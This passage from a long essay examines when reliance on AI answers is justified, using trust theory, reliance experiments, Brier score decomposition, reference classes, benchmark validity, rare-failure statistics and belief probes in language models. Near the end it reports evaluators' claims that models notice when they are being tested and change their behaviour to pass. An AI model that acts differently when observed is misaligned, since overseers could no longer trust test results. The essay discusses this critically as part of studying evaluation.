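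They expect falsifiability to matter more as AI overtakes people in some fields, because evaluators who can't tell whether an answer is right will have to ask whether the reasoning is plausible, consistent and testable. But they acknowledge that a model's stated justification often doesn't describe how it reached its answer, so a user could learn by checking it carefully whether the answer can be defended, but not why the system gave it.

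These accounts can disagree about a single system. Suppose the dermatologist's system is right 92% of the time, gives no sources or reasons, and has a certificate from a demanding independent tester. Simion and Kelp could call it trustworthy because it does what diagnostic systems are meant to do. Ferrario would say that the dermatologist's confidence in it is justified if such certificates are usually reliable. Marchal and colleagues would find it competent but not falsifiable, and Karnatak and colleagues would deny that she has adequate grounds to rely on any particular answer.

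### Whether machines can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think that talk of trustworthy AI is a mistake. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, assesses AI against three kinds of account of trust. Affective accounts require the trusted party to have emotions, and normative accounts require that people can hold it responsible for what it does. AI meets neither condition. It does meet the conditions of rational accounts, which treat trust as a prediction of how well someone will perform, but Ryan argues that these accounts describe reliance rather than trust. He worries that telling people to trust AI strengthens their existing tendency to treat it as human. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

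*Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 reply to critics of Simion and Kelp, appeals to the way people ordinarily talk. Drivers say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's battered one. A sceptic who holds that people can trust only what could betray them must say that all these drivers are mistaken, and explain why the mistake is so common. The sceptic could reply that people also say their printer hates them, which doesn't show that printers can hate.

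Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, answers the sceptics differently, by pointing out that philosophers have never agreed on what trust between people is. A small child trusts a parent without weighing evidence, while colleagues may trust each other's competence without affection, so no single definition automatically applies to machines. He proposes treating trust as a property of reliance, roughly how little someone monitors a system while relying on it. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, use the same idea to connect explanations with trust, since explanations can affect how much monitoring a system needs.

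Trust in this sense can easily grow faster than the evidence for it. If a dermatologist checks one answer in ten from a system that is right 92% of the time, she will find an error only once per 125 answers on average, even if her checks never miss one. Rarer errors are even harder to notice. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 answers, someone who has received 200 answers has an 82% chance of never having encountered one. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to "calibration debt". They offer the idea as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a measured effect.

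The sceptics are probably right that today's AI can't betray anyone, and their point matters when people decide who should answer for a mistake. But it doesn't help the dermatologist decide how closely to monitor her system. Dorsch and Deroy, who share the sceptics' view of moral trust, still wanted users to know how reliable a system is.

### Replacing a user's reasons or adding to them

If a system is more reliable than its user, she also has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes two answers. One, which he calls AI preemptionism, is that the system's verdict should replace her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski has defended a similar view about human authorities. The other, the total evidence view, is that she should add the verdict to the reasons she already has.

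The main argument for replacement comes from track records. Suppose the system is right about 920 of 1,000 patients and the dermatologist is right about 860. Both are right about 820, only the system is right about 100, only she is right about 40, and neither is right about the other 40. If she always defers to the system, she gets 920 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she can expect to get 890 right, so this compromise does worse than deferring.

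She can beat 920 only by picking out the cases in which she is more likely to be right than the system. Suppose she overrules it for 30 patients and is right about 20 of them, where the system would have been right about eight. She now gets 932 right, which is better than either could do alone. She might manage this if she knows something the system doesn't. Suppose it gives a 92% probability of rosacea and 8% of an allergic reaction. She then gets an allergy test result that is 20 times as likely if the patient has the allergy than if the patient has rosacea. The odds in favour of rosacea fall from 92:8 to 92:160, a probability of 37%. But if the system had already taken the test into account, she would be counting the same evidence twice, and should leave the probability at 92%.

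Lange favours the total evidence view. He thinks a system's good record can lead users to assume that it has considered everything they know, and that a doctor who drops her own reasons for an unexplained verdict may be left with no reasons at all. He also argues that AI lacks the signs that give away an unreliable human expert, such as hesitation. That is less true than it was, since some models now often say they don't know. His rule is that a user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

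- the question is outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, she should defer. The rule is therefore closer to replacement than its name suggests, because in an ordinary case the dermatologist's own reading of the photo doesn't count. But to apply the rule, she has to know where the system was tested, what mistakes it makes and what information it had, so the rule is useful only to someone who can check these things. Lange hopes that staying alert for exceptions will also keep experts from losing their skills. He admits that few current systems would meet his requirements for an authority.

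### What helps people tell right answers from wrong ones

Studies can test whether people can pick out those exceptions. Researchers call reliance appropriate when a person who was wrong follows correct advice, or when a person who was right ignores incorrect advice. A display that makes people agree with all advice would make the first outcome more common and the second less common, so a study has to report both.

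Showing people a system's confidence has helped them rely on it more selectively but hasn't always improved their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone's income was above a certain level. The model's confidence scores helped them judge when to rely on it but didn't make their predictions more accurate. One likely reason is that they had too little knowledge that the model lacked. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the user can't come up with a better one.

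*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations improve the decisions people make with AI help. Participants, about 100 in each condition, judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was about as accurate as they were. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

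In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with language models, whose explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But sources can also mislead. Chanda and colleagues found that citations that seemed to support wrong answers often led physicians to give up right ones.

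An explanation that raises reliance on wrong answers can still look like an improvement. Suppose a system gives 920 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and users refer every answer they reject to a specialist. Explanations raise the share of right answers they accept from 85% to 95%, and the share of wrong answers they accept from 50% to 75%:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
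| Right answers accepted | 782 | 874 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 60 |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 822 | 894 |

An evaluator who counts correct decisions will prefer the version with explanations. It avoids 92 unnecessary referrals but lets through 20 more errors, so it is better only if accepting a wrong answer is less than 4.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one. A hospital would probably consider accepting a wrong answer much worse than that.

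Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people, who tried to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when checking an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. This fits the view that access means what a user can check in practice, because a user can easily verify a highlighted path through a maze but usually not a paragraph of medical reasoning.

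The wording of an answer also affects how much people trust it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to match the models' confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure", people's estimates became more accurate and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

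How an AI system words its uncertainty can affect whether people accept its answers. Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less and got more answers right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Both results depend on the model expressing doubt in the right places, since the same wording will lead people away from good answers if the model sounds unsure about them.

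Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people, for example by having some decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. People who were made to think first relied less on wrong suggestions than people who only saw explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. In an experiment with 400 people, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three changes to a language model's advice, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make reliance more appropriate, because people also rejected good advice.

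Complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is therefore hard to achieve. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Today's models outperform people more often than the models in those experiments did, so losses could now be more common. Ferrario and colleagues add that an average gain can hide worse results for some groups of patients, and that a small gain may not justify long hours of monitoring.

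Karnatak and colleagues can accept most of this evidence. They warn of "misinformed deference", in which a user pays careful attention to a misleading signal, and they want interfaces to direct users to better evidence instead of just slowing them down. They also describe AVA, a system that answers questions about development policy and has had more than 2,200 professional users. When AVA had only about 50 reports to draw on, it declined 40–70% of questions, and users thought it wasn't very capable. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was too weak. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and users might have been more patient with a better system anyway, but it suggests that they learn what "I don't know" means from how often they see it.

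They would still deny that experiments on acceptance and rejection can show whether reliance is warranted, because someone may accept a right answer only because of how the screen presents it. A reliabilist will ask whether that person would also have accepted a wrong answer. Suppose a light turned red beside every wrong answer and green beside every right one. Users could sort the answers perfectly without inspecting any evidence, and once they knew the light's record, it would be odd to call their reliance unwarranted. But no real confidence score or citation is that reliable, and a user who can inspect the evidence has a chance of noticing when one is wrong.

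## Whether a good test score justifies relying on the next answer

When a user can't inspect the evidence for an answer, she has to rely on the system's record. That record covers questions somebody has already marked, and hers isn't one of them. People who think accuracy and calibration are enough need to justify the inference from those questions to hers. That inference can fail in several ways, and better measurement fixes only some of them.

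### Calibrated but useless

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that shows what she lacks. It splits the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, into three parts:

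Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Meteorologists call the first part "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, defines the parts by grouping together all the days with the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability Pₖ on nₖ of N days, it rains on a share oₖ of those days, and it rains on a share ō of all days. Then

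calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (oₖ − Pₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (oₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. The forecaster who always says 30% has one group of days, in which oₖ, Pₖ and ō are all 0.3. Her calibration error and resolution are both zero, so her Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

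Now suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days. A second forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of them. She gives a 10% chance on the other 150, and it rains on 15. A third forecaster sorts the days the same way but says 70% and 30% instead.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
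| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The third forecaster is wrong by 20 percentage points every day and still beats the first. Anyone who had kept her record could correct her forecasts by reading "70%" as 90% and "30%" as 10%. Zhu and Ebert explain in a guide to checking forecasts that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but can't improve resolution. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) proves that calibration can also be corrected as the forecasts come in. If someone replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster gave the same forecast, the Brier score falls in the long run by the whole calibration error, whatever the weather does.

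Murphy's formula also explains the dermatologist's choice between two systems that are each right 92% of the time. The one that states 95% on some answers and 70% on others has a Brier score of 0.0016 − 0.0182 + 0.0736 = 0.057. Its rival always states 92%, so its miscalibration and resolution terms are both zero and its score is 0.0736. The first system is slightly miscalibrated, but its resolution lowers its score by about eleven times as much as the miscalibration raises it.

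An evaluator who reports resolution beside calibration error would therefore catch the 30% forecaster, but she still has to be careful with the total Brier score. A system that is right 99% of the time on an easy test, and always states 99% confidence, scores 0.0099. That is far better than either of the dermatologist's systems, although the system has no resolution. Siegert adds that the overall average is often a poor baseline. He examined forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a similar score for quantities. Their resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees when he compared them with a forecast based on the previous summer instead of the long-run average. Similarly, a medical system would get much more credit when compared with always guessing the most common diagnosis than when compared with a family doctor.

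### Passing without knowing anything

The forecaster who always says 30% has to know how often it rains. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. If she uses a random device to choose her forecasts, she can be sure that they will become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather.

She needs the randomness because any fixed method can fail. An opponent who controls the weather and knows her method could make it rain exactly when her forecast is below 50%. It would then rain after every low forecast and stay dry after every high one. But if she picks 49% or 51% at random, and the opponent must choose the weather before she picks, he can't match the rain to her forecast. If it then rains more often than she has been forecasting, she raises both numbers, and if it rains less often, she lowers them.

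Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends beyond calibration tests. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, describe it with a tester, Alice, and a supposed expert, Bob. Alice wants a test that an expert who knows the true probabilities will very probably pass. If her test uses only the forecasts Bob actually makes and the outcomes, Bob can also pass with high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes, even if he knows nothing. If Bob knew how the outcomes were generated, he could announce the true probabilities and pass. The minimax theorem then implies that he has a single randomised strategy that works well however the outcomes are generated.

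Alice therefore can't use such a test to decide whom to hire. If she offered a fee for forecasts and a larger fine for failing, an ignorant Bob would accept, because he would hardly ever pay the fine. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that he can't be sure of passing, but he has to say in advance what he would forecast after every possible history. But for any finite list of theories Alice has about how the weather works, Bob can still arrange to pass almost certainly as long as one of them is true.

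These theorems show that good calibration isn't by itself evidence of knowledge. They concern a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast and who is trying to pass the calibration test. A language model that answers a fixed set of questions gets no such feedback, so the theorems don't show that its calibration comes from gaming the test. But developers can adjust a model's confidence between rounds of testing.

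Alice could require a low Brier score, but that would rule out some real experts as well as an ignorant Bob. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, nobody can expect a better score than 0.25. Alice can avoid this problem by comparing forecasters who face the same weather. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a test called cross-calibration, which groups days by the combination of forecasts made and checks each forecaster's calibration within each group. On the 50 days when the first forecaster above says 30% and the second says 90%, it rains 90% of the time, so the first forecaster fails, though she is perfectly calibrated on her own. According to *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass, whatever strategies her rivals use.

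*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) discusses another method, which is to compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to everything that happened. Over the 200 days, the second forecaster's probability is more than a trillion trillion times the first's.

Evaluators can easily compare many AI models by giving them the same questions. But comparison reveals a forecaster's ignorance only if one of her rivals knows more than she does. A ranking also doesn't show that the best forecaster is good enough to rely on.

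### Which cases the rate belongs to

Suppose an evaluator has a system with good resolution and an accuracy of 92%. The dermatologist's next patient has dark skin and a rash on her face. The evaluator can look up the system's record in several ways:

| Test cases | Number | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |
| Rashes on the face | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Patients with dark skin | 100 | 78 | 78% |
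| Rashes on the face of patients with dark skin | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Every row is accurate, and the patient belongs in all of them. Statisticians call the set of cases behind a rate its reference class. The choice of reference class can also change which system looks better. A rival system that is right 90% of the time in every group would do worse than the first system on the full test but better on cases like this patient's.

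The bottom row fits the patient best but rests on ten cases. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. If the evaluator kept adding details, such as the patient's age and the day of the visit, the class would eventually contain only this patient and have no track record.

This is the generality problem that reliabilists face. The dermatologist's belief came from "using this system", from "using this system on facial rashes" and from many other processes, some reliable and some not. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman have pressed this objection for decades. Their own theory is evidentialism, under which the dermatologist should use everything she knows about the patient. That seems to help, since it leads her to the bottom row, but she still has to decide how much ten cases should count against a hundred.

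She could blend the groups by treating the 78% for dark skin as worth 20 extra cases, which gives an estimate of (7 + 15.6) / 30, or 75%. Using the 92% for all patients instead, with the same weight, gives 85%. Both calculations are reasonable, and the ten-point difference comes from whether she thinks this patient is more like other patients with dark skin or more like patients in general.

The same problem arises when a system states its confidence in each answer, because "answers marked 95%" is one more reference class. Those answers might be right 97% of the time for light skin and 80% for dark skin. An evaluator should check calibration separately within each group she thinks of, but there are always more groups than she can test.

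### How test questions are chosen

Researchers rarely define the set of cases that their test questions are meant to represent. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what a test is supposed to measure.

Of these benchmarks, 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 17% used random or stratified sampling to choose questions, and at least 27% included questions chosen because they were readily available. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare models in 16%. About half (53%) gave evidence that the benchmark was valid.

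Random sampling is the main reason a test score can support a prediction about the next case. If an evaluator draws 1,000 cases at random from a hospital's files and the system gets 920 right, she can infer that it would be right on about 92% of the rest. If she picks cases because they are easy to find, she can still calculate a margin of error in the same way, but she has no grounds for applying it to the remaining files.

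Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward ones. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K to be generally valid for its stated purpose, but they doubt its validity as a test of logical reasoning.

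The review has limits. Two reviewers who coded the same benchmark agreed only moderately. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses tests that AI companies built and never submitted to a conference. But researchers can fix most of the faults it found, and they don't need a theory of justification to sample randomly, although a random sample of existing files can't include next year's patients.

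### Right once and right every time

A model can also give different answers to the same question. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two checks from psychological testing: repeating an identical prompt to see how much the model's choices vary, and changing details that shouldn't matter. It argues that a benchmark with unstable results won't predict behaviour even in its own narrow setting. That is true of single answers but too strong for averages, since tosses of a fair coin vary but the long-run frequency of heads is easy to predict.

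Rewording a question can greatly affect how often models answer it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of each question. On GSM8K, the median model got 94% of the questions right in their original wording, 98% in at least one wording and 78% in every wording. The original wording wasn't systematically easier or harder than the others. Most of these models must have been weak, since the median score on SimpleQA was 3%, and the 78% would fall further with more wordings. But the result is a good example of how one question can belong to two reference classes, because an exam uses the printed wording while users ask in their own words.

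The best models have the same problem to a smaller degree. In November 2026 Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, whose questions are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% right. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries. The same five models averaged 86% by that measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

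The 86% measures how often the models got all 16 answers in a family right, so it doesn't mean that the next answer has a 14% chance of being wrong. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%.

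Whether mistakes cluster can decide which of two systems is better. Suppose one system has a 97% chance of being right on every question, each time anybody asks. Another is always right on 95% of questions and always wrong on the rest:

| | Random mistakes | Fixed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one try | 97% | 95% |
| Right on four tries out of four | 89% | 95% |
| Right by majority vote of three tries | 99.7% | 95% |

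The first system is more likely than the second to be right on a single try, but less likely to be right four times in a row. But a user who asks three times and takes the majority answer can remove nearly all of the first system's mistakes and none of the second's. All five leading models solved every family of tasks when given four tries, so they seem able to do the tasks, but not consistently.

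Rojas points out that small error rates compound when a system works through many steps. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, a task becomes more likely to fail than succeed once it reaches 23 steps. A doctor asking one question needs the single-try success rate, while a company running an unsupervised agent needs something closer to the rate of succeeding on every try.

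Neither figure is a success rate for everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam overrepresents questions that models get wrong. This makes it good for finding weaknesses, but someone asking more ordinary questions should expect fewer mistakes.

### Rare failures

Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row, and some uses need a far lower rate. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

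p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the "rule of three", an evaluator who sees no failures in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 clean runs support a claim of less than 1 in 1,000. Supporting a claim of a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the 1-in-1,000 claim then requires about 4,700 runs.

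Many safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to eight sets of prompts that try to get harmful answers out of models. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and a 59% chance on AdvBench's 520. Even the largest set, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to bring that chance below 5%. For a rate of 1 in 100, seven of the eight sets are large enough to do so.

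Evaluators can measure much lower failure rates if a computer can write and mark the questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates with a million samples for each type of school maths problem. On one type, three models that all looked close to perfect had failure rates of 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%, so the worst failed about two and a half times as often as the best. When a model never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate was 0.00053%, or about 1 in 190,000. The reference class was very narrow, though, because all those samples came from a single template.

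The rule of three also assumes that the test would detect any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a marker catches only half of a system's dangerous answers, 3,000 runs with none flagged support an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the rate of dangerous answers, instead of 1 in 1,000.

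Independence is harder to achieve. An evaluator might make 3,000 prompts by writing 300 and rewording each nine times. If a model always treats the ten versions alike, she effectively has only 300 independent runs and can claim only a failure rate below 1 in 100. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

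Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that when an assessor isn't sure that test runs are independent, a perfect record can sometimes leave her less confident than a record with a few failures. Their examples come from nuclear power and self-driving cars. A perfect record probably has this effect because it may mean that the tests are too alike to reveal a fault, while scattered failures suggest that the tests vary. Salako and Zhao also find that favourable results will eventually lower an assessor's confidence unless she has enough of it before testing starts.

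### Taking a record to a new place

All these calculations concern further runs of the same kind. Engineers who assess self-driving cars often have to judge safety under new conditions, because a car that has driven safely in one environment may move to another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, combine the evidence from the new environment with a weighted amount of the evidence from the old one. They state a few constraints on what a reasonable prior opinion about the car's safety could be, then calculate a conservative bound that holds for every prior that meets them.

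A cruder version shows how much depends on the weight. Suppose a diagnostic system has gone through 3,000 cases elsewhere without a dangerous mistake, and then 300 at a new hospital. If each old case counts for a fraction w of a new one, the rule of three gives a bound of

3 / (300 + 3,000w)

The hospital can claim a rate below 1 in 1,100 if w is 1, below 1 in 200 if w is 0.1, and below 1 in 100 if w is zero. The 3,300 results don't determine w. The hospital could learn how similar the two places are by testing more of its own patients, but once it had tested enough to find out, it would no longer need the old record.

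A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Evaluators told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and may change their behaviour to pass. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, said it is very hard to be sure that results hold outside the settings tested, though he also thinks that tests have given strong evidence on some important questions. Longer tests don't help, because a model that recognises 300 prompts as a test can probably recognise 3,000. Checking a sample of real conversations would help, but this can only be done after people have started to rely on the system.

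Better metrics can still make a score a much better guide to the next answer. Reporting resolution shows when confidence carries no information, repeating and rewording questions reveals inconsistency, and larger random samples shrink the margin of error. These may be enough for a thermometer or a maths template, where new cases closely resemble old ones. But the results alone can't establish how much weight to give evidence from another hospital, whether to use the 78% row or the 92% row, or whether a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. An evaluator who leaves these questions out of her report is still assuming answers to them, usually that w is 1.

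Such assumptions are factual claims, so someone who thinks accuracy and calibration are enough can accept them without accepting a separate norm of justification. She can say, as a reliabilist, that if the new patients are like the old ones, relying on the record is justified even if nobody wrote the assumption down. That may be right about the dermatologist's belief, but the hospital has to decide before it knows whether the patients are alike. It can require a written statement of which patients, system version and kinds of question the 92% covers.

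## Judging what an AI system believes

Even if the dermatologist learned exactly which cases the 92% covers, she could still wonder whether the system's answer reflects what it believes. It may have named rosacea only because her question hinted at it. An evaluator can check the answer against a biopsy without knowing anything about beliefs, but comparing it with what the system believes requires some standard for identifying beliefs. Kim made the same argument about people.

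Suppose a traveller hears a stranger say an unfamiliar word whenever it rains. She can conclude that the word means "rain" only if she assumes the stranger can usually tell when it's raining. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought all interpretation starts by assuming that the other person's beliefs are mostly true and fit together. David Lewis thought we should also expect people to make the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training.

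### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) adapt this idea to language models in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look inside the model because its behaviour is weaker evidence of belief than a person's. An economist can find out what someone believes by paying them for good forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not be motivated by it. However, researchers can read all of a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. They often use a probe, a small separate program that estimates from those numbers whether the model treats a sentence as true.

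For an internal signal to count as a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein think it should meet four conditions, each of which is a matter of degree:

- accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model ought to know;
- coherence: it is logically consistent, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change it;
- uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects;
- use: the model draws on it when deciding what to write.

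A signal can meet one condition and fail another. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained "not". When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. A probe that ignored "not" would do about as badly. If it got 80% of plain sentences right, it would get 20% of their negations right, or 50% of an equal mix.

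A signal can also be coherent without being accurate. One that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories would be consistent, but it would mark "a detective lived at 221B Baker Street" as true. The evidence on uniformity is mixed, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models seemed to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities. Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing it. If they push "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends going out in the rain with a newspaper, it was probably using the signal.

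Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate. They concede that this may be more appealing philosophically, because a model trained on lies could believe falsehoods for good reasons. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models succeed. Accuracy is a sensible standard for finding beliefs, but a signal can pass all four of their tests without anyone checking whether the evidence supports the belief, which is what an evidentialist most wants to know.

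### Whether a model can be irrational

A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but norms of rationality don't apply to things like toasters. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call such things "arational" and argue that some language models are arational too.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you aren't. A model that has only learned to predict text is supposed to match its training data. If that data repeats a popular myth, an internal state that represents the myth is working correctly. They conclude that such a state isn't a belief, and that the model has no reason to be consistent, because the internet text it learned from isn't. But developers usually train models further, and this training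 can reward truthful answers. The internal states are then partly meant to be true, so they can be beliefs, and contradictions among them are faults.

Herrmann and Levinstein would reject the first half of this argument. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. A text predictor might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. The two sides disagree about whether a state is a belief because of what it does or because of what it is supposed to do. This disagreement matters little for commercial chatbots, which have all had further training, but the second half of the argument also has a problem. Human raters reward answers that they *think* are true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and they also reward answers they like. So it is unclear whether a chatbot's internal states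 are supposed to be true or to please.

Even if norms of rationality apply to a model, it is hard to tell whether the model is breaking them. It may contradict itself because it is irrational or because it is matching contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues report early experiments in which a model's probabilities were about as incoherent as its training data. They think this largely suggests that rational norms are effective, but a model that merely copied the data would produce the same result.

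They also propose a way to measure a model's credence, or strength of belief. Ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities the model gives to every way of saying yes, and do the same for no. Then

credence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose the question is whether a rash is rosacea, and the model gives 54% to yes, 36% to no and 10% to saying that it isn't a doctor. Its credence that the rash is rosacea is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.6. The definition also allows it to have a credence of 0.6 that the rash isn't rosacea.

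### Belief as a way of predicting

An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by adopting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps us predict what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes this approach but warns that it works less well for language models than for animals or people, because a small change in context can change what a model seems to believe.

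Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well a single number between 0 and 1, a degree of belief, can represent everything a model says about a case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then used answers of one kind to predict answers of the other.

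This worked well for the most capable models, where the predictions usually put two cases in the right order 80–95% of the time (chance is 50%). It worked much less well for weak models. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be told that it should recommend a test if the chance of disease is above 20%, that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. All three imply a threshold of 20%. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability, while the strongest models made nearly the same decisions in all three versions.

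Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had started with. So a system's belief about a patient may depend partly on the run.

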